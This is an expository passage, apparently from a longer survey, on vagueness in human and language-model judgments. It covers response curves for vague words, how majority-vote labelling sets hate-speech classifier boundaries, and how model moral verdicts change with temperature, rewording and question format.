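*P*(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *x*₀)))

Here *x* is the position of the case on the scale, *x*₀ is the midpoint, where "yes" and "no" are equally common, and *k* is the steepness. Suppose a rater's midpoint for "warm" is 18 °C and her steepness is 0.5 per degree. She says "yes" 12 percent of the time at 14 °C, half the time at 18 °C and 88 percent of the time at 22 °C. With a steepness of 2, the rise from 12 to 88 percent would take two degrees instead of eight. As *k* grows, the curve approaches a step, with a sharp boundary between "no" and "yes".

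Two raters with different midpoints put the boundary in different places. If they share a midpoint but differ in steepness, they agree on where the boundary is but not on how wide the borderline region is. A single agreement score combines both differences.

A group's curve is harder to interpret than one person's, because a gentle slope can arise when each person has a firm threshold but the thresholds differ, or when each person's own answers vary. As with models, we can only tell these apart by asking the same rater the same questions repeatedly.

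### Two studies from 2021

*Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme, 2021) compared how people and a model called LXMERT answered yes/no questions about photographs. The questions came from two public datasets, VQA and GQA, and contained the words "sunny", "cloudy", "adult", "young", "new" or "old". LXMERT receives an image and a question and chooses from a fixed list of answers.

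For VQA, ten people answered each question, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues counted a case as borderline if even one of them disagreed. About half the cases were borderline. On "sunny", LXMERT matched the recorded answer 99.67 percent of the time when the ten people were unanimous and 69.78 percent of the time when they were not. Some drop is expected, since another person would also miss the recorded answer more often on images people disagreed about.

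The model's confidence is stronger evidence that it differs from people. People who answered on a slider from "no" to "yes" placed borderline images near the middle, while LXMERT's probabilities stayed close to 0 or 1, sometimes on the wrong side. It could also have answered "partly cloudy" or "overcast", but it gave more than 98 percent of its probability to "yes" and "no" combined, usually nearly all of that to one of them.

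Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then fitted S-shaped curves to both sets of scores. The human scores lay close to their curve, with errors about a tenth as large as the model's, while the model's scores fitted no better than random numbers. This comparison favours people because the researchers ordered the images by average human score rather than by a physical measure such as cloud cover, so the human curve had to rise smoothly. They also excluded annotators who landed on the majority's side of the slider less than 75 percent of the time. A stricter test would order the images by one group's scores and plot another group's. Still, a model with a human-like boundary would have shown a slope along this axis, but LXMERT's answers jumped between the extremes.

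Stengel-Eskin and colleagues attribute the difference to training on single right answers. The training data mark each sky as either cloudy or not cloudy, much as a majority label would. A model could still learn to hedge if similar skies had the answer "yes" in some training examples and "no" in others, but LXMERT did not learn to. The researchers never trained a second model on graded answers, so they did not test their explanation.

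The same pattern appeared in text. People and three language models judged whether definitions were true, including doubtful ones such as "a separation is the state of lacking unity". The typical error around the fitted curve was 0.051 for people and 0.326 for random numbers, and the models' errors were close to or above the random figure.

In *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, Misra and Rayz (2021) tested how a language model applies vague words to temperatures. They used RoBERTa, further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 13,410 sentence pairs, such as "It is 70 degrees in the living room" and "It is warm in the living room", they recorded the probability the model gave to the second sentence following from the first.

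The scores for "warm" and "hot" generally rose with the temperature. The curve for "hot" resembled the curve for "warm" with every value squared. Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy sets, had represented the word "very" by squaring values in this way, so "hot" was roughly "very warm" for this model. But the individual scores were noisy. At 70 degrees in the living room, the model gave 0.93 to "cool", 0.90 to "warm" and 0.71 to "hot".

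A measurable scale also allows a check that needs no human answers, since the same temperature should get the same judgment in Celsius and Fahrenheit. RoBERTa did not always pass. It gave "warm" almost no probability below 0 °C but did not show quite the same pattern below 32 °F, the equivalent temperature. At 50 °C, it favored "cold" over "hot", as it might if it treated the number as Fahrenheit. Misra and Rayz suspect that the model was trained mostly on American text. They did not collect human answers, so they could judge RoBERTa's curves only against their own sense of temperature.

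Both studies are dated because LXMERT and RoBERTa are far smaller than current models and were not built to follow written instructions. Later researchers have put similar questions to newer models.

### "Many" and "a few"

In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) studied "few", "a few", "some", "many" and "a lot of". Each of 203 English speakers rated 100 statements about photographs, such as "There are many horses in the image", on a slider from completely inaccurate to completely accurate. The 1,089 photographs showed between 2 and 100 objects, with small and large counts equally represented. Ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose with the count, and ratings for "few" and "a few" fell.

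The ratings depended on the number of objects, the area they covered in the picture and their usual size in real life, but a statistical model that included all these factors explained only half of the variation in them. Wong and colleagues remark that twenty people at a conference would hardly seem like many, but twenty toddlers there might.

The study tested five models that take both images and text, in three ways. One test measured how likely each model was to produce each statement when describing the amount in the picture. LLaVA-OneVision came closest to human ratings, with correlations of 0.52 for "many" and 0.54 for "a lot of", but InstructBLIP and Molmo barely distinguished the five words. The resemblance to human ratings disappeared when the models were asked a more general question, "How would you describe the image?"

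In another test, the models rated the statements from 0 to 100, as the people had. Two models mostly failed to return a number. The other three gave mainly extreme ratings, so a gradual curve appeared only in averages over many images. In the last test, which was multiple choice, Molmo's answers did correlate with human ratings, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.35 depending on the word.

So a model may use "many" differently when it describes a picture than when it judges someone else's description. *VAQUUM* did not test whether the same is true of "harmful", but if it is, a model's judgments of messages are weak evidence of how it uses the word in its own writing.

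### "Unlikely" and "possible"

Researchers can reverse the test for probability words by giving the word and asking for the number. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked each of 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, ten times about each of eleven expressions. They compared the answers with human averages pooled from 20 earlier studies.

The models' average answers put the words in the same order as people's, and the two averages were almost identical for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. The human average is misleading because some people answer near zero and others near fifty, so a model that answered 37 would agree with neither group.

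Models also tended to give higher numbers than people for the other words between the fixed points. The gap looked about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues consider this difference only suggestive. The general upward shift matters more in practice. If a model describes side effects as unlikely, a patient may assume a lower risk than the model assigns to that word.

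The shift also makes models look more coherent than people. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their numbers would add up to 100. People's averages add up to 85 and the models' to about 96. Because the human total falls short of 100, a shift that raises both numbers brings the total closer to it.

Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers less variable but increased the differences between models. It also introduced strange errors. For "almost certain", one small model gave an answer of 1 percent, with the explanation that the text of the prompt itself was very unlikely to occur.

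Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model could translate a number into a word and back. A model that always returned 50 would be off by 25 points on average. Limited vocabulary causes some error even in a consistent model. If the model uses *k* evenly spaced values, each covers 100/*k* points, and the average distance to the middle of that range is 25/*k*. GPT-5.5 used 15 values, which gives a minimum error of 1.7 points, and its actual error was 4.5. Four smaller models had average errors above 25 points, and for one of them, Mistral-7B, the results were indistinguishable from chance.

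The study used one wording of each prompt, and its human averages come from surveys that are decades old. However, a different method gave a similar result for "possible". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, measured how much uncertainty people attach to 115 expressions and examined the words models chose when answering questions. They found that models often attach less uncertainty to "possible" than people do. The uncertainty people attach to a model's hedges predicted whether its answers were correct in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, the prediction was worse than chance.

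### How context moves the boundary

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 carry out instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" by setting a percentage. With the temperature at zero, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced 50 percent in all 30 runs. The model was perfectly consistent on these words but did not distinguish between them. "Moderately" usually produced 45 percent, less than "slightly" did.

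Stating the current percentage changed the results. When it was 0 or 5, strong words such as "drastically" led to settings about 40 points higher than weak ones. When it was 75, all ten words typically led to a setting of 80. Some convergence makes sense, because starting at 75 leaves less room for an increase. Tabach tested only one model and had no human answers to compare with the model's, so the study can't show whether people would have converged as much.

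The form of a question can also move a boundary. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026), naming three candidate places in a question about what was "close" or "far" moved the models' boundary towards the distances typical of the dataset. Huang similarly found that people's judgments of withered leaves depended on the other leaves in view.

### What carries over to "harmful"

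A vague word can lack a stable boundary even when it describes something measurable, such as distance. In *Conceptual Vagueness in Human and LLM Representations*, Wang, Janowicz and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to sort articles on migration by whether they concerned "long-distance" or "short-distance" moves, terms migration researchers often use. Informed readers agreed only moderately with one another. The models' answers varied about as much and also showed no stable boundary.

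The articles generally did not use the words "long" and "short", so raters had to infer the distance from indirect signs before classifying it. The disagreement therefore came partly from missing information and partly from the vagueness of the words.

Some of the method transfers to harm. A researcher can vary only the number of insulting messages in a case of harassment and plot how often a rater says "harassment" at each number. Researchers can also check for problems found with simpler words like "cloudy" and "slightly", such as giving extreme scores to middling cases, changing the boundary with the question format, or treating different degrees as the same. Since these problems occur with simpler words, moral disagreement need not be the cause when they occur with "harmful". A model that does well with "unlikely" may still do badly with "harmful", because harm adds other difficulties.

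Harm has no single agreed scale. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observe that "tall" clearly picks out one property. Harassment depends on at least the number of messages and how nasty they are, and raters may weigh these differently. Suppose two raters score each episode by adding the number of messages to a weighted nastiness score. One episode has 12 messages and a nastiness of 1, and another has 4 messages and a nastiness of 3. A rater who counts each point of nastiness as 10 messages scores them 22 and 34, and finds the second worse. A rater who counts each point as 2 messages scores them 14 and 10, and finds the first worse. Because the raters order the episodes differently, there is no common axis on which to compare their midpoints.

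Researchers can compare raters on many dimensions at once. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) does this for emotions, using 17 dimensions and eight models. The models agreed closely on pride and happiness and much less on disgust and fear. This kind of comparison shows how far apart two raters' profiles are, but not the point at which either would stop applying a word. Researchers can also order cases by graded human ratings, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did with skies. For a moral category, though, the order depends on whose ratings they collect.

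People also dispute where the threshold for harm should be, even when they agree on the facts. A moderator may know exactly where most people draw the line on harassment and still think they tolerate too much. When a model's curve for "harmful" differs from the average human curve, whether the model should change is part of that dispute. For "unlikely", by contrast, closeness to the human curve is a reasonable goal, because a model whose midpoint is far from its readers' will mislead them.

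## How training labels decide where the boundary falls

A classifier learns where "hateful" begins from labelled examples, so its boundary depends on who labelled them and how the developers combined the labels. Suppose three people label the post "Refugees have ruined this street. Ship the lot of them home," and two choose "hateful" while one chooses "offensive". Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) gave annotators these two labels and a third, "normal", to build *HateXplain*, a public dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. They handled such disagreements in the usual way.

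### Instructions, verdicts and the majority label

Instructing and screening workers can remove some disagreement before the main labelling task begins. Mathew and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them a definition and examples of each category. In a trial round, 621 workers labelled 20 posts each, and the researchers kept the 253 who classified the posts accurately. This may have excluded workers with an unusual idea of hate speech.

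Disagreement also depends on what annotators are asked to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one belief that the guidelines specify. A researcher studying what different groups find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a platform that wants a model to apply its policy needs prescriptive ones. The 2–1 split over the refugee post is information about people's beliefs if the labels are descriptive, but if they are prescriptive, it means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. The developers should then find out which.

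Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group was asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and had low agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. The second was asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" but given only a short definition, and its kappa was 0.15. The third had detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The posts that divided the first group also tended to divide the second, so people given a short definition seem to fall back on their own beliefs, even when asked about criteria.

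Röttger and colleagues warn that many datasets neither record the range of annotators' beliefs nor apply one belief consistently. *HateXplain* arguably has this problem. The definitions and the trial round suggest prescriptive annotation, but the researchers settled disagreements by vote instead of investigating them, so we can't tell whether the person who called the refugee post offensive holds a different belief about hate or misapplied the definition.

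The vote gives the post the single label "hateful", the same label it would have if all three people had chosen it. Mathew and colleagues left 919 posts out of their analysis because all three people chose different labels. Larger panels need a rule for ties. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of hate speech datasets in African languages in which the label "hate" took priority when four people split two against two. Such a rule puts more posts on the "hate" side of the boundary without changing anybody's verdict.

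Majority voting also favours the annotator in the middle. Suppose three annotators consider insulting messages harassment once they reach 5, 12 and 40 a day, respectively. The majority label changes at 12, and would still change there if the most lenient annotator's threshold were 400. In a large dataset, different people label different posts, so the boundary also depends on which annotators happen to get each post.

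### From the label to the verdict

During training, the classifier's penalty for each post is usually the cross-entropy:

Loss = −Σ *p*(*y*) ln *q*(*y*)

Here *q*(*y*) is the probability the model gives to label *y*, and *p*(*y*) is the target. If the target is the majority label, *p* is 1 for "hateful" and 0 for the other labels. The penalty is then 0.41 if the model gives "hateful" a probability of two thirds and 0.01 if that probability is 0.99, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

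A soft label keeps the full split as the target, with two thirds on "hateful" and one third on "offensive". A model that reproduces this split gets a penalty of 0.64, the lowest possible. A model that gives 0.99 to "hateful" and 0.01 to "offensive" gets a penalty of 1.54. Training therefore pushes the model towards the split.

Majority labels exaggerate any lean in annotators' opinions, though they don't always produce near-certainty, since similar posts may get different labels. Suppose that 60 percent of possible annotators would call each post in a group hateful and the rest would call it offensive. If one person labels each post, about 60 percent of the labels will be "hateful". If the majority of three people decides, the share rises to about 65 percent, and with 25 people it rises to about 85 percent, so the labels look more certain even though opinion is just as divided.

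In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) compare training a simple classifier on individual verdicts with training it on majority labels. They assume that each annotator's chance of saying "yes" follows an S-shaped curve, like the response curves for "warm". A classifier trained on every individual verdict recovers the curve's true steepness. One trained on majority labels finds the same midpoint, but its curve gets steeper roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of annotators. With four times as many annotators, the curve is about twice as steep and the borderline region looks about half as wide.

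Their analysis also gives a reason to keep majority labels. If the developers have assumed the wrong shape for the annotators' curves, a classifier trained on every verdict eventually stops improving as verdicts per case are added, while one trained on majority labels keeps improving slowly. But the theory assumes that all annotators share one midpoint, so it doesn't cover people who disagree about where hate begins, as the three people with different thresholds do about harassment.

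For a new post, the program usually returns the most probable label. It returns "hateful" when the probabilities are 0.95 for "hateful" and 0.05 for "offensive", and also when they are 0.67 and 0.33. Soft labels can therefore improve the scores without changing any of the labels the program returns. But a platform that removes posts only when the probability of "hateful" is at least 0.8 would remove the post in the first case and leave it up in the second.

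### Disputed posts in HateXplain

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tested whether other training methods handle disagreement better than majority labels do. The three annotators disagreed on 48.7 percent of the 15,383 training posts in *HateXplain* and on 950 of the roughly 1,900 test posts. Of those 950 posts, 405 (42.6 percent) were split only between "hateful" and "offensive". Annotators disagreed most often on posts with the majority label "offensive" (67.9 percent), followed by "hateful" (50.5 percent) and "normal" (35.5 percent).

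Muhumuza and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement is concentrated at the boundary between "hateful" and "offensive". But "offensive" is the middle category, so people can confuse it with either neighbour. They don't report how many of the other 545 disputed posts were split between "offensive" and "normal" and how many between "hateful" and "normal", so the line between "offensive" and "normal" may be just as contested.

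The researchers trained three classifiers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. One learned from majority labels and one from soft labels. The third, a per-annotator model, had a shared network with a separate output for each of the 106 people who had labelled at least 50 training posts. The researchers averaged these outputs to get the model's prediction.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator |
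|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all test posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, posts split only between "hateful" and "offensive" | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong on those posts | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

All three were much less accurate on disputed posts than on undisputed ones, and the per-annotator model's accuracy fell the most, by 28 points. Its accuracy was especially low on disputed posts with the majority label "offensive", at 24.5 percent, compared with 45.4 percent for the model trained on majority labels. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the outputs merges the annotators' views again. They say that jury learning, a method for choosing whose views count, might avoid this. They conclude that no change in training can repair the damage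 done by majority voting, and that developers should change how they collect labels.

The accuracy figures do not support this conclusion well, because accuracy here means matching the majority label. An annotator chosen at random from the three would match that label every time on a unanimous post but only two thirds of the time on a 2–1 split. The annotators themselves therefore have a gap of 33 points, larger than any model's.

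Even a model that predicted the distribution of people's opinions perfectly would match the majority label less often on split panels than on unanimous ones. Suppose that 60 percent of all possible annotators would call a post hateful and 40 percent would call it offensive, so the model answers "hateful". A random panel of three splits 2–1 for "hateful" with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, and 2–1 for "offensive" with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.4², or 0.288. The model therefore matches the majority on 0.432/0.720, or 60 percent, of split panels, compared with 77 percent of unanimous ones. On split panels, it does no better than the classifiers trained on majority and soft labels did on posts split between "hateful" and "offensive".

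The same point applies to other datasets with majority labels. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) points out that such a label can make a model look wrong for choosing an answer that as many people gave as gave the label itself.

In the same study, the model trained on majority labels matched the majority on 57.9 percent of disputed posts and the dissenting annotator on another 29.1 percent. On the remaining 13 percent or so, it gave a label that none of the three annotators had chosen. About two thirds of its apparent errors on disputed posts therefore matched a minority opinion.

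The finding about confidence is more convincing. A well-calibrated model is wrong more often when it is less sure, so its average confidence on its errors should be lower than its overall accuracy. On posts split only between "hateful" and "offensive", the model trained on majority labels was right 59.5 percent of the time but had an average confidence of 71 percent when it was wrong, so it was overconfident. Training on soft labels narrowed the gap, with an average confidence of 65 percent on errors and an accuracy of 60.5 percent. The per-annotator model's average confidence on errors was 50 percent, below its accuracy of 55.3 percent. The other training methods therefore helped with the confidence scores but not with the classifications.

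### Different thresholds or careless labelling?

Majority voting does less harm if the dissenting annotators misread the posts. Muhumuza and colleagues tested this using the words that annotators had highlighted to justify their labels. For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had. Among pairs who disagreed over "hateful" and "offensive", 58.2 percent had an overlap of at least 0.5, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

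This suggests that the annotators noticed the same words but had different thresholds for hate, though two people could also highlight the same slur if one of them had misunderstood the definition of hate speech. Mathew and colleagues report that they could not always get the original annotator to do the highlighting, so some highlights may come from people who did not give the verdicts.

Some labels also appear to be plain mistakes. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a classifier disagreed with the labels on 597 of 1,922 *HateXplain* test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed these posts and found problems with the labels of 335. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language aimed at a group, and the line between "offensive" and "hateful" was inconsistent. The reviewers looked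 only at posts where the classifier disagreed with the label, so their result doesn't show how common bad labels are in the whole dataset. It suggests that mistakes and different thresholds both contribute to disagreement among annotators, but three verdicts per post are too few to separate the two.

Three verdicts are also too few to identify the disputed posts reliably. If people are evenly divided on a post, three chosen at random will still all agree a quarter of the time. Röttger and colleagues estimate that it takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds, to represent opinion on a single post accurately.

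### Other tests of soft labels and per-annotator models

Muhumuza and colleagues used one dataset and one small model family, but tests on other data mostly support their findings about soft labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared soft and majority labels on three tasks. The task closest to judging harm was judging how polite a text is, with about seven annotators per text. The others were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 annotators per pair, and recognising objects in photographs that people find hard to classify, with 50 per photograph. The researchers trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed model, and repeated each comparison ten times with different random starting points.

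Soft and majority labels gave the same accuracy on politeness, 52.0 percent, and did not differ significantly on the photographs. On the sentence task, soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8 to 55.3 percent. They also brought the models' probabilities closer to the annotators' split on all three tasks. Singh and colleagues measured this distance by KL divergence, the amount by which the penalty exceeds its lowest possible value. For the refugee post, that is 1.54 minus 0.64, or 0.9. Singh and colleagues report that soft labels reduced the distance by an average of 32 percent, but the reductions in their detailed results are 13, 16 and 32 percent, which average about 20.

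Training on soft labels also made the models' uncertainty match annotators' disagreement more closely, but the improvement was small in absolute terms. On the sentence task, the correlation between the two rose from 0.13 to 0.28. Even with 100 verdicts per case, the trained model did not reliably identify borderline cases.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) examines disputed and undisputed cases separately. Soft labels brought the models' probabilities closer to people's verdicts on the disputed cases but made little difference on the others. An average over all cases would have hidden much of this benefit, just as an overall kappa can hide disagreement on borderline messages.

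The evidence on modelling individual annotators is more mixed. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work on abusive language in which per-annotator models predicted even the majority label better than standard models did. One obstacle is that many annotators label very few posts. In one emotion dataset that Belay and colleagues discuss, annotators labelled between 3 and 4,800 posts each. To address this, they measure how often each pair of annotators agrees, cluster those who tend to agree, and train one output per cluster. For posts in Nigerian Pidgin, for example, this grouped eleven annotators into three clusters.

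Belay and colleagues tried this on 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering hate speech, sentiment and emotion. They report that clusters worked better than either majority labels or separate models of each annotator. This is a much broader test than the one on *HateXplain*, and it suggests that the per-annotator model's poor results there may not apply to every way of modelling dissent. But Belay and colleagues also scored their models against majority labels, so a model could score higher without representing the minority any better.

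Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that disagreement matters for data, training and evaluation, and that few researchers consider all three. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that changes the evaluation for models that learn from disagreement. In one task, a model must predict the full split of verdicts on a case, and in the other, the verdict of each named annotator. Neither task rewards a model for giving the majority label with false certainty. The 2025 datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference, though the previous edition had included hate speech. Scoring the three *HateXplain* models in this way could show whether they misjudge people's opinions or only fail to predict the majority label from three annotators.

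### Does the classifier discover a boundary or create one?

A classifier with a fixed threshold draws a sharp line between harmful and harmless messages. An epistemicist might hope that this line is the hidden boundary of the word "harmful". Williamson argued that we can't find such a boundary, partly because nobody can survey how all speakers use a word, and partly because nobody knows how that use determines what the word means. Some philosophers reply that technology is removing these obstacles, because companies now record an enormous amount of language and linguists already have theories of how use determines meaning. On this view, we could one day use an app to find out whether a wall is mauve or lavender, and vagueness would be ignorance that we can reduce.

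Their example of a real system that does this is a plant classifier. It learns from specimens that botanists have labelled, then determines that a plant nobody had been able to classify is an orchid. If a botanist had mislabelled an orchid among the specimens, the classifier might have learned a different boundary, but that boundary would have been wrong because the plant would still be an orchid.

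The comparison with "hateful" is weak because botanists can check a doubtful label against a plant's ancestry and anatomy, which don't depend on what anyone calls it. No similar test can show which label is wrong for the refugee post, whose majority label would have been "offensive" if one worker had voted differently. Linguists' theories don't help much either, because they rely on judgments such as whether one sentence follows from another. People can agree that a harassed person has suffered harassment without agreeing on how many messages amount to harassment.

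A classifier's sharp output is not evidence that the concept has a sharp boundary, because a program that must return one label will draw a line either way. That line would move if the developers changed the question, the annotators, the rule for ties or the threshold, even though English speakers would still use "hateful" as before. An epistemicist can answer that instruments often give different readings of a real quantity, as badly made thermometers do. But we can calibrate a thermometer against the freezing point of water, and nobody has proposed anything comparable for hate. Williamson, who defends epistemicism, denies that "hateful" must start being true of a comment at the point where most speakers would call it hateful. So even on his theory, a classifier that reproduced majority labels perfectly might put the boundary in the wrong place.

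A supervaluationist can accept the classifier's line as one of many admissible sharpenings of "hateful" if it gets the clear cases right. On this view, the developers created the line, so they need a reason for putting it there and not somewhere else. Software that explains a classifier's output can't supply that reason. It might show that the words "ship the lot of them" contributed most to the refugee post's score, which explains why the post was classified as hateful but doesn't justify the line's position.

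## How verdicts change within one model and between models

A language model asked twice about the manager's message may give two different verdicts. This can happen because the software picks the answer at random from the model's probabilities, because the second request words the message differently or puts the question in another form, or because the model has just judged other messages in the same conversation. Switching off the random choice is the easiest remedy, but it removes only the first cause.

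### Repeating the same prompt

The temperature setting, *T*, controls how random the choice of answer is. The software divides the model's scores by *T* before converting them into probabilities. If the score for "harmful" exceeds the score for "harmless" by *z*, the probability of "harmful" is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)). With *z* = 0.4, the model answers "harmful" on about 60 percent of runs at *T* = 1 and on 98 percent at *T* = 0.1. At *T* = 0, the software always picks the answer with the higher score.

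A temperature of zero therefore turns a slight lean into a fixed verdict without making that verdict any better justified. On every run, a message with *z* = 0.01 gets "harmful" and one with *z* = −0.01 gets "harmless", and a user who sees only the verdict can't tell either from a confident one. If an irrelevant detail of the prompt caused the lean, the verdict is still arbitrary even though it is repeatable.

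In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) examined whether a model that gives one answer also assigns probability to other valid answers. They gave OpenAI models number sequences with several valid continuations, much as 2, 4 can continue with 6 or 8. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4's next number fitted the rule it gave in a separate prompt 82 percent of the time. But text-davinci-003, the only model whose probabilities the researchers could read, almost always assigned the other valid continuations more probability than any wrong one. The tests used number puzzles, but a borderline message also has more than one defensible answer.

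Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same verdict in practice, as Ayyagari's repeated comparisons showed. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarised 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, and asked each of three models 20 times which party should win each case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners on different runs for 10.6 percent of the cases, GPT-4o for 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 50.4 percent. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument, for example over whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than "necessary".

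Outsiders can't establish the cause, because the companies don't publish enough about how they run these models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention rounding as one possible cause. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding another 0.4 gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A server may add the numbers in a different order on each run. These differences matter only when two options have almost equal scores. But these models wrote a long analysis before naming a winner, and one different word early on can change everything after it.

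### Rewording the case

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports the largest test of how rewording affects models' moral judgments. The test used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 judged each post three times, and could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote eleven altered versions of each post, and the four models judged every version once.

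Three of these versions made only a trivial edit, which removed a sentence, changed a detail such as the time of day, or added a remark on a topic such as the weather. The verdict differed from the most common verdict on the original post in 7.5 percent of these cases. The three runs on the unaltered post disagreed in 8.3 percent of cases, with a range from 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1 to 13.4 percent for DeepSeek. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits mostly produce no more change than rerunning the same post does.

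This comparison understates the effect of the edits. Three runs on the same post count as disagreeing if any one verdict differs, whereas an edited post gets only one new run, which has to contradict the majority of the earlier three. If only two verdicts are possible for a post, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, three runs fail to agree with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*). A fourth run contradicts the majority with probability *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + 4*p*(1 − *p*)), which is between one third and two thirds as large. At that ratio, repetition alone would have changed about 3 to 5.5 percent of verdicts, compared with the 7.5 percent that changed after trivial edits. Irrelevant details therefore seem to change some verdicts, though not many.

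Another six versions added a sentence that helped or hurt the narrator's case, and 10.8 percent of verdicts changed. In one post, a man describes nudging his girlfriend away from caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed no one. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was in the wrong, three of the four changed their verdict to blame him. Across all posts, this kind of self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

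When a model changes its verdict because a sentence was added to a story, the change may not be an error, since the added sentence may be relevant. If a narrator admits to having behaved the same way before, a reader has some reason to blame him more. Tests that reveal who is speaking raise the same difficulty. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) reports that four language models changed some of their hate speech verdicts when researchers added explicit or implicit signs of the speaker's ethnicity, such as dialect. A model that judges a sentence hateful only because of its dialect is treating people unfairly. But a word that is a slur from an outsider can be friendly between members of the group it names, so a moderator may sometimes need to know who said it.

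### Changing the form of the question

The two remaining versions in the Reddit study kept the conflict but changed how the post presented it. One retold it in the first person without the forum's jargon, and 21.3 percent of verdicts changed. The other retold it in the third person, about "the main person", and 27.3 percent changed. For 37.9 percent of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under every trivial edit but changed with the viewpoint. However, the prompts for these versions also replaced the forum's crude labels with neutral ones such as "in the wrong". A model might reasonably judge someone's conduct wrong without labeling them an "asshole", so viewpoint may not explain the whole effect.

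Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions for 100 unaltered posts. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5 percent. The move changed far more of GPT-4.1's verdicts (39 percent) than Claude's (11 percent), although GPT-4.1 had been the most consistent model when the prompt stayed the same. So a model's consistency on one prompt is a poor guide to how it will behave on another.

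When the models received only the post, with no request for a verdict, 55 percent of verdicts changed. In the larger sample that included altered posts, the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent, because the models tended to offer sympathy and practical advice. Part of the 55 percent is measurement error, because another model sorted these free-form answers into the five categories. In a sample that included many ambiguous answers, it agreed with one human reviewer on only 47.5 percent and with another on 55.9 percent. The models were probably still less likely to blame a narrator who hadn't asked for a verdict, since the sorting was much more reliable on whether the narrator was to blame at all.

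The paper concludes that the form of the task matters more than any other change it tested. That ranking is uncertain because the two groups of tests used different mixes of posts. The tests of instructions used equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and these verdicts were the least likely to change.

Models that write out long reasoning before answering were also inconsistent. Four of them, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

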